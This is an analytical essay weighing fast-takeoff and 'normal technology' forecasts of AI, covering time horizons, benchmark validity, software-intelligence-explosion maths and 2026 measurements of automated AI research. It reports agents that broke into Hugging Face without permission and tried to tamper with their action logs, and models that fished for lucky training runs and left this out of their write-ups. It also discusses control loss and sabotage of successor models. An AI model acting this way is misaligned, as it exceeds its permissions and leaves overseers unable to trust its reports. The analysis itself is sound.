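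GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and o3 almost two hours. METR first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated 2026 test, estimates that they have recently grown by a factor of about ten a year, doubling every 3.6 months. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a large share of computing budgets.

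When an automated coder arrives depends heavily on how quickly horizons double. If they must double six more times, that takes 33 months at 5.5 months per doubling, Kokotajlo's earlier estimate, and 24 months at four months per doubling, his estimate in April 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that he had also reduced the 80%-success horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at the new rate.

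The second revision is a judgement about what level of ability is enough, and the time-horizon data can't settle it. When disappointment with GPT-5 sent readers to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called it strange that a single product could change anyone's view of where AI was heading, even though these readers were moving towards their side. That criticism applies to only part of Kokotajlo and colleagues' revision, because they had several reasons besides a single product.

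By comparison, the details of METR's statistics matter little. The current test has about 230 tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines different analytical choices. Capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10–15%, which is at most about one month of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The data also lag somewhat because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models and may leave some out.

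The bigger problem is that nobody knows what horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that people disagree strongly about whether growth will keep accelerating. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, by estimating how quickly uplift minus one doubles. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, and that extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. Uplift is closer to a measure of real work than a test score is, but extrapolating it depends on knowing the present uplift, which companies often estimate by asking their own staff.

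The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, covers a wider range of abilities. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. According to *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, against a previous record of 169. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score soon afterwards. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals around four months of progress at that rate. The index is good for detecting an acceleration, but no particular score marks strong AGI.

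### Test scores and real work

Narayanan and Kapoor object that benchmarks have poor "construct validity", meaning that they don't measure what people take them to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards memorising law, which language models are good at, and includes little of what lawyers do all day. The easiest tasks to test also tend to be the least representative. For example, sorting legal requests by subject is easy to mark because each has a right answer. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but filings are hard to mark because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

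High average scores can also conceal unreliability. In his keynote, Narayanan described two agents that both score 70%. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely use it for those, while the other fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it almost useless without supervision. His team measured models released over about two years for consistency, robustness to small changes, detection of their own mistakes and the severity of their failures. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This matters for strong AGI because it would have to be at least as reliable as top humans.

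The *AI 2027* side concedes part of this. All the signatories thought it possible that AI would beat experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. None would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The camps disagree about how large this gap between benchmark performance and practical reliability is, and how long it will last. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought such failures would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer.

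Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also consider a few benchmarks more informative than the rest, such as RE-Bench, which tests AI on machine learning research. An AI's score on it may be a poor guide to its ability in law or medicine, but their forecasts depend on AI research being automated before those professions. The bar exam is therefore a better argument against predictions of sudden mass unemployment than against predictions of early strong AGI.

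A similar dispute arose over how accurate *AI 2027* had been so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of them replied that the leading AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's predictions.

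Revenue is a reasonable answer to the complaint about artificial tests, because customers pay for tools they find useful. But some of those tools still need a person to check the work, so high revenue is compatible with the normal technology view. METR's later estimate of the pace at Anthropic is more direct evidence about uplift. If the factor of 1.7 is right, the speed-up from AI there is about five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate covers only one company, and METR, which put the total speed-up at about two, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Still, it makes the objection based on low uplift much weaker.

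### What an early date would leave open

Early strong AGI would remove Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for putting systemic harms first, but it could also make those harms much worse. If a company built strong AGI in 2029 and kept it under perfect control, the company could run as many copies of a top engineer, lawyer or lobbyist as its computers allowed. The people these copies replaced could no longer rely on moving to new tasks, since AI would learn those too. Inequality and concentrated power would then be the most urgent problems, and the company's perfect control over its AI would concentrate power further.

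If the company lost control of the same system, catastrophic risks would come first. The date is 2029 in both cases.

An early date does matter indirectly, because it leaves researchers and governments less time to prepare. Take the invented figures from the comparison of expected damage, in which inequality costs 100 units and loss of control costs 20,000. Loss of control ranks first if its probability is above 0.5%. Suppose the probability is 0.1% if strong AGI arrives late and 2% if it arrives early. If *q* is the chance of an early arrival, the overall probability is

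0.02q + 0.001(1 − q)

which passes 0.5% when *q* is about 21%. On these numbers, the forecasts of November 2026 would be more than enough to reverse the ranking. But if good controls kept the risk at 0.4% even after an early arrival, loss of control would rank second however certain the early date became. The example holds the damage from inequality fixed, too, and early strong AGI might well increase it.

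Someone can also accept an early date for strong AGI but doubt what many people expect to follow. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often make together: that recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformation of the world are each imminent. Strong AGI in 2028 would make all three more plausible without guaranteeing any of them. Its effect on the ranking would also depend on how quickly AI then went from human level to far beyond it.

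## How would a fast takeoff change the ranking?

The usual case for expecting a fast takeoff starts with an AI company that has a fixed number of chips and an AI system that can do all of the company's research. The system runs on those chips and looks for better software, such as ways to train a model with less compute or better ways to use one. Each improvement lets the company do more research with the same chips, which leads to the next improvement. This loop could run much faster than one that depended on new hardware, because nobody would have to build a chip factory.

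A company that automated its AI research would begin with an enormous workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate its size in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. Models working on AI research problems produce about 500,000 tokens in what they count as one researcher's working day. They therefore estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

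That figure assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, warn that the first such systems might have to think for so long that 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expect the cost to fall quickly afterwards. A milder speed-up may have already begun, if METR is right about Anthropic. However, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence.

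### When progress speeds up

Extra researchers won't speed up progress for long if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. In a toy example from Eth and Davidson, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months and progress slows down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half and progress speeds up, even though the work has become harder. Progress stays at the same pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before.

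Eth and Davidson express this balance as *r*, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. They count software as having doubled when AI's intellectual output rises as much as it would if the company could run twice as many copies.

The effect on speed follows in two steps. To double software once, cumulative research has to double 1/*r* times, which means growing by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. But by then the company also has twice as much research labour, because its software is twice as good. So with fixed computing power, each doubling takes

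2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go like this:

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |
| r = 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| r = 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months for the top row. Nobody expects this, and the formula will stop holding at some point before then.

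The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not its initial speed. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which *r* is only 0.7, so progress is slowing, but the huge new workforce has cut the time for the first doubling to one month. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. They think this is roughly comparable to a year of AI progress today from all sources, including better hardware, but it would start from AI that can already do the work of an AI company's researchers. A takeoff could therefore take only a few years even if *r* is below 1.

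### Estimates of r

The evidence on *r* comes mostly from the history of human research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill also consider the data poor. For example, they measure research effort by counting the people who publish in a field, which is a weak measure of how much work those people did or how good it was.

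Such estimates may be too high, because computing power grew quickly throughout the period and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. They may also be too low, because most leave out improvements that engineers make after the main training run, such as better tools and prompts.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central values and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But their calculation averages Ho and Whitfill's results in a way that implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace, with *r* unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years,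 which is still very fast.

Most of these calculations also start from full automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead models AI taking over research task by task. Progress in capability lets AI do more of the tasks, and progress in efficiency lets it do the tasks it has already taken over with less computing power. Tadepalli finds that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. Recent progress in capability probably is fast enough, but progress in efficiency is right on the borderline, and the acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations. Eth and Davidson had put the chance at 30–60% if computing power stayed fixed and nobody deliberately slowed things down. Both results leave the question open, but Tadepalli's approach suggests that the most useful thing to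 measure is how fast the leading models are becoming more efficient.

### The brakes

Diminishing returns are already part of *r*, but the formula leaves out several other things that could slow the loop down.

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson said that the strongest objection was that experiments need computing power. AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, so even a million brilliant researchers sharing one data centre would have to wait their turn. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't solve this by themselves, because a company would also use them to train larger models, and the experiments would have to grow too.

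It is unclear whether experiments have to be that large. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by catching bugs before it starts and stopping it once the answer is clear. Eth and Davidson still take the objection seriously enough to lower their best guess for *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. This objection alone makes them unsure whether progress would speed up at all.

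Training also takes time, and a large run can last three months or more. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run instead of making the model bigger. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, even an endless series of runs would take only eight months, because 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the runaway growth in the top row of the table is impossible unless the "generation time", the time needed to go round the loop once, shrinks towards zero. Ord expects it to reach a floor, after which growth would probably settle to a steady exponential rate.

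Ord's argument rules out the most extreme mathematical scenarios, but it still allows very fast progress. If the generation time stopped falling at one month and each generation made the software twice as good, the growth rate would stop rising, yet software would still improve about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with fourfold at a doubling time of six months.

AI may also run short of data. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress beyond 2028. AI research suffers less from this than most fields, because an AI system can test a change to a program immediately, while in biology it has to wait for cells to grow. This could produce AI that is superhuman at programming and mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything else, which would give people more time to respond.

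Finally, there must be some limit to what software can do on a given set of chips, and *r* has to fall to zero as AI approaches it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, guess that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before reaching that limit, equal to 6–16 years of progress at recent rates. They think that AI which had taken over AI research would probably (about 60%) make more than three years of progress in less than one, but give only a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Ord adds that the process could stall much earlier, for example at the limit of neural networks, even if some other design could do better.

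Any of these brakes might prevent a fast takeoff, but none clearly would. Several would only slow an absurdly fast takeoff to a very fast one, which could still leave people too little time to respond.

### What speed does to each risk

A fast takeoff makes loss of control more likely, partly because people have less time to learn from mistakes. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company had given about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. In August, investigators from METR and Redwood Research published a report on the agents' behaviour.

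Even a quick investigation takes a month or so. If software doubles every six months, it improves by only about 12% in that time, so the findings still apply to the latest model. If it doubles every two weeks, it improves more than fourfold, and the findings are about a system that the company no longer uses.

Oversight designed for weaker systems may also fail. Davidson estimated in the 2023 talk that progress ten times faster than usual would be like going from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to almost GPT-4 in a single year. This leap would start from AI as good as the best human researchers, and alignment methods that had worked until then might stop working as the systems improved. The people in charge would be less able to notice because they would have stopped doing the research themselves. A misaligned system might also sabotage the training of its successors, so that one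 undetected failure would spread to every later model.

Misuse becomes more dangerous if defences improve more slowly than weapons. Chan and colleagues use the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject it person by person. The imbalance is smaller in computer security, where AI can look for flaws and repair them at the same speed, although companies can still be slow to install the repairs. So a fast takeoff raises the risk of a pandemic more than the risk of a devastating cyberattack.

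A fast takeoff also widens the gap between the leader and everyone else. The leader's software is about 1.4 times as good as that of a company three months behind if software quality doubles every six months, and eight times as good if it doubles every month. If the leader then lost control of its system, there might be no other company with AI good enough to help contain it. The gap could frighten governments, and Chan and colleagues warn that a state might attack a rival before the rival's lead became decisive. A lead that large would also concentrate power, which is a systemic harm.

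AI could also speed up safety research, and if it did so as much as it sped up everything else, the balance of risks might not change. Ord thinks dangerous work would more likely speed up more, because it is hard to accelerate a company's deliberations or a society's attempts to understand what is happening. This seems right for anything that requires legislation or manufacturing. It is less obvious for technical alignment research, which AI systems could do on the same chips as the dangerous work, provided that people could tell whether to trust the results.

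### Continuous or discontinuous

A fast takeoff can be continuous or discontinuous, and people who call it implausible often have the discontinuous kind in mind. In a discontinuous takeoff, AI's abilities would jump to a much higher level without passing through those in between, perhaps because a single insight turned an AI from a mediocre researcher into a superhuman one overnight. In a continuous takeoff, AI passes through every level, though it may do so quickly.

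*AI 2027* forecasts a continuous takeoff. Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project and Alexander write that its model contains no discontinuities, only curves that grow very fast. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Eth and Davidson likewise assume only ordinary improvements that feed back into research.

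Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original essay that the role of automation in AI development would probably grow gradually, and that there would be no "singular, discontinuous moment" at which self-improvement began. *AI 2027* agrees, so this can't be what the two camps disagree about.

The *r* = 2 row of the table shows why continuous progress is not much of a safeguard. Software takes about 15 months to become 16 times better, then less than four months to do so again. It passes through every intermediate level both times, but more quickly the second time. When Narayanan told Cotra that he expected people to learn from small failures before a large one, he relied on progress being continuous, but people also need enough time between the small failures and the large one.

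Outsiders might see a sudden jump even if progress was gradual. If the company in this example released one model in month 15 and the next in month 19, the public would see a 16-fold improvement all at once. The intermediate versions would have existed only inside the company, so nobody else could have learned from their mistakes.

### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that all this concerns the wrong limits. In the 2025 guide, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power are external to AI systems, and should be, so AI cannot remove them by improving "its own technical design". Even a brilliant system can't find out whether a drug works without giving it to patients, or how a new tax affects a country unless somebody introduces the tax. Societies will limit how often AI can run such experiments. The system also needs people to give it money, access and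 authority before it can do much with its knowledge.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research means more progress. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. The essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan adds that AI could make this worse, because researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas. If so, millions of copies of one AI researcher might behave more like a very fast individual than a scientific community, and *r* would be lower than history suggests.

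Alexander and his colleagues answer the first of these arguments under the heading "speed limits". Narayanan and Kapoor had used self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, to show how slowly AI learns in the real world. But teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours of practice, so much faster learning is evidently possible. Alexander and his colleagues conclude that the cars were slow because they learned too little from each hour on the road, and they see no reason why AI should never learn at least as efficiently as a person. They say the same about knowledge of society. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a sufficiently efficient learner could discover a great deal from them without running any experiments. They accept that crowding might one day stall AI research.

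Teenagers learn to drive quickly, which is good evidence against the claim that learning has to be slow, but weaker evidence against the claim that testing has to be slow. Examiners can pass a teenager after one short drive because everyone has long experience of how newly qualified teenagers drive, and nobody has such experience of a new kind of AI. A trial to show that a drug is safe for two years of use also has to last two years, however clever the designer.

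However, testing only causes delays when people have to wait for the results. It can delay a new drug or a driverless lorry, but an AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to try a new algorithm on its own computers, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's external limits are therefore a strong argument that a fast takeoff would not transform the economy overnight, but a weaker argument that it couldn't lead to disaster in the meantime.

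### Which takeoff would reverse the order

On Narayanan and Kapoor's premises, fast progress inside a laboratory would not put catastrophic risks first. If a company's software improved a thousandfold in a year, but people still approved the important research decisions, no model got more access until it had passed its tests, and the company strengthened its controls as its models improved, AI would be far more capable without being much more powerful. Systemic harms would still come first. They would also come first if a brief burst of progress ended before any controls failed.

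Catastrophic risks would move ahead of systemic ones in a takeoff that removed people from AI development. Narayanan comes close to saying so in the September note, which singles out full self-improvement as the danger to human control. If AI designed, trained and approved its own successors faster than anyone could examine them, audits would become a formality, and the premise that people can control AI without solving alignment would be false.

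The order could reverse without a discontinuity. Taken literally, the exception for discontinuities in Narayanan's AI as Normal Technology keynote would not cover the scenario in *AI 2027*. But his example was recursive self-improvement, so he probably meant any break with the pattern of earlier technologies, including a continuous one. A literal jump would not by itself reverse the order. If the new system had no access to anything important and its developers noticed the jump, the external limits might hold, though there would have been no smaller failures to learn from.

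The speed of AI improvement is best compared with how long people take to check it. Suppose a thorough audit takes three months. With *r* at 2 and a first doubling of six months, auditors begin with plenty of time. After a little over 13 months, when the fourth doubling starts, the software more than doubles before they can finish an audit, and the company must wait for them or go ahead without them. With *r* at 0.5, the second doubling takes a year, and the auditors have more time for each new model.

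## How far has AI research been automated?

In 2026 several groups tried to measure how close AI is to taking over an AI company's research, the usual starting point for a fast takeoff. Their findings look hard to reconcile. AI agents failed when outside researchers gave them whole research projects. Yet Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August, and METR thinks the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled.

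### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced the shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask its authors to review the result as they would a submission to a leading conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same problem.

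They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. One was about language models' personas and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for experiments and full web access.

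The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to do worse and get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

But the original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable ideas that resembled the authors' own early ones, but went wrong when experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested six approaches, mostly on artificial data, abandoned them all within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author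 of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when a good researcher might have started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed, because an agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The logs are more informative, because they show the same mistakes in both runs. Most of these mistakes recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its whole budget in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. The markers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that probably doesn't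 explain scores this low. Kapoor and Narayanan are both on the core team, and the paper discloses that some of the team's members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

The result favours the normal technology view, at least for the models of mid-2026. But the AI reviewer spotted many of the same flaws as the human experts, which could support the other camp. If AI can reliably recognise bad research, a company could use its verdicts to train models to do better research, and progress might be quick. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer had good judgement or would have rejected any paper, because neither paper deserved to pass.

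### A training method the models had never seen

Epoch AI made the task easier in one respect by giving the models a score to improve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

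On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the two methods over similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by luck, which Fable 5 described in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them. Fable 5 and Sol may have behaved differently because they had a single number to raise. Either way, a company can't save much of its researchers' time if they have to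 check every result for tricks like this.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing its report. The human method was probably in both models' training data, but they still didn't fully match it. So agents can have trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one, and the phrase "all of the engineering" in the shadow evaluations seems a little too optimistic as a general description.

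This is also a single case, and Fable 5 may understate what Anthropic has because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. But newer models haven't closed the gap in ordinary work. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

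### What the companies report

In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude was writing it. The company added that the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

A large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research, because researchers' other work may not get faster. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and only the coding speeds up. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the week's work takes 22.5 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If it becomes 45 times as fast, the work takes 20.4 hours, which is only about two hours less and a speed-up of just under 2 times.

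Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers research as a whole, not only code. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how the company concluded that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). The scale comes from Epoch AI, which had listed over sixty research tasks and rated how far AI could automate each.

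By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

Claude rated its own role, so the ratings may be biased. They also measure its share of the work rather than of the progress, and one decision about what to train next may matter more than a thousand routine jobs. Still, going from under 1% to 26% in six months is a big change even if the exact numbers are off, and it favours the *AI 2027* camp. The absence of full autonomy is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

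In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, the document describing the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this. Saving a few weeks on one project would fit either camp's view.

### Estimates of the speed-up

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research range from almost nothing to a factor of twelve. They measure different things and are often based on staff impressions.

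The AI Futures Project's August forecast drew on an experiment by METR, a staff survey at Anthropic and a private estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports the highest figure, which comes from informal comments by Anthropic staff about the company's internal models. METR's figure is the lowest, and it is probably too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join the experiment.

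| What AI speeds up | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers' tasks | 1.04–1.2 | METR experiment |
| AI research labour | 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate |
| Work of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4 | Staff survey |
| Work of Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | About 12 | Informal reports |

People are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

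METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem with a controlled experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one well-defined task. It also compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

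The most important estimate is of progress rather than labour. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

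When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Counting unreleased models also makes a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

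Even a real acceleration could have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to come from reasoning models, which people had invented. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the recent acceleration doesn't come from faster growth in computing power. METR is much less sure of its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted the reasons, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

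The 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use in their forecasts depends on that guess. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase above the old pace gives roughly that figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). If the true acceleration were 1.4, the same calculation would give 1.3. Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

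### Can both kinds of evidence be right?

Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than progress has. AI improves through larger training runs as well as better software. If computing power grows at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better software needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra arrives at a factor of about ten for labour.

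That is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations. A researcher doing the same mix of work can become ten times as fast only if the tasks that AI doesn't speed up previously took at most a tenth of the researcher's time. AI would have to speed up almost everything, apparently including choosing questions and judging results, which the agents did badly.

The most likely explanation is that people still supply the judgement, and that this takes them little time. An experienced researcher can tell an agent in a minute that its dataset is too small, then leave it to run experiments for a day. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such guidance, so a mistake in the first few hours ruined the whole week's work. An agent that is nearly useless alone could still be a huge help to someone who knows what to ask for.

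Companies may also depend less on open-ended research than the shadow evaluations assume. Agents have already beaten experts at some tasks with a clear score, such as making the training of small language models more efficient. If much of the progress at AI companies comes from such tasks, agents could speed it up even if they can't write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress comes from these tasks. The index that METR used is also built from well-specified tests, so it could rise quickly while performance on messier tasks improves slowly.

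Cotra's factor of ten may also be wrong. The formula behind it is very simple, and a smaller acceleration would need much less labour. The outside tests could also be out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models tested.

### When would the loop be closed?

AI can double a company's rate of progress while the company still depends on its researchers. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much and automation is plausibly a cause of the speedup. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But the threshold measures speed, and a very good tool could double the speed of research once without increasing it any further.

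The feedback loop would be closed if AI chose the questions, ran the experiments, judged the results and trained a successor that did all of this faster. A company could test for this by giving a team led by people and a team run entirely by AI the same computing power for several months, then comparing the models they produce. If the AI team did at least as well, the company could repeat the experiment with that team's new model in charge. Faster progress in the second round, with the same computing power, would be strong evidence that the loop had closed.

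Outsiders could look for weaker signs, such as agents passing dozens of shadow evaluations marked by experts who didn't know which papers came from AI. This would show that agents had gained the judgement they now lack, and would count against the normal technology view, although writing a good paper still falls short of training a better model.

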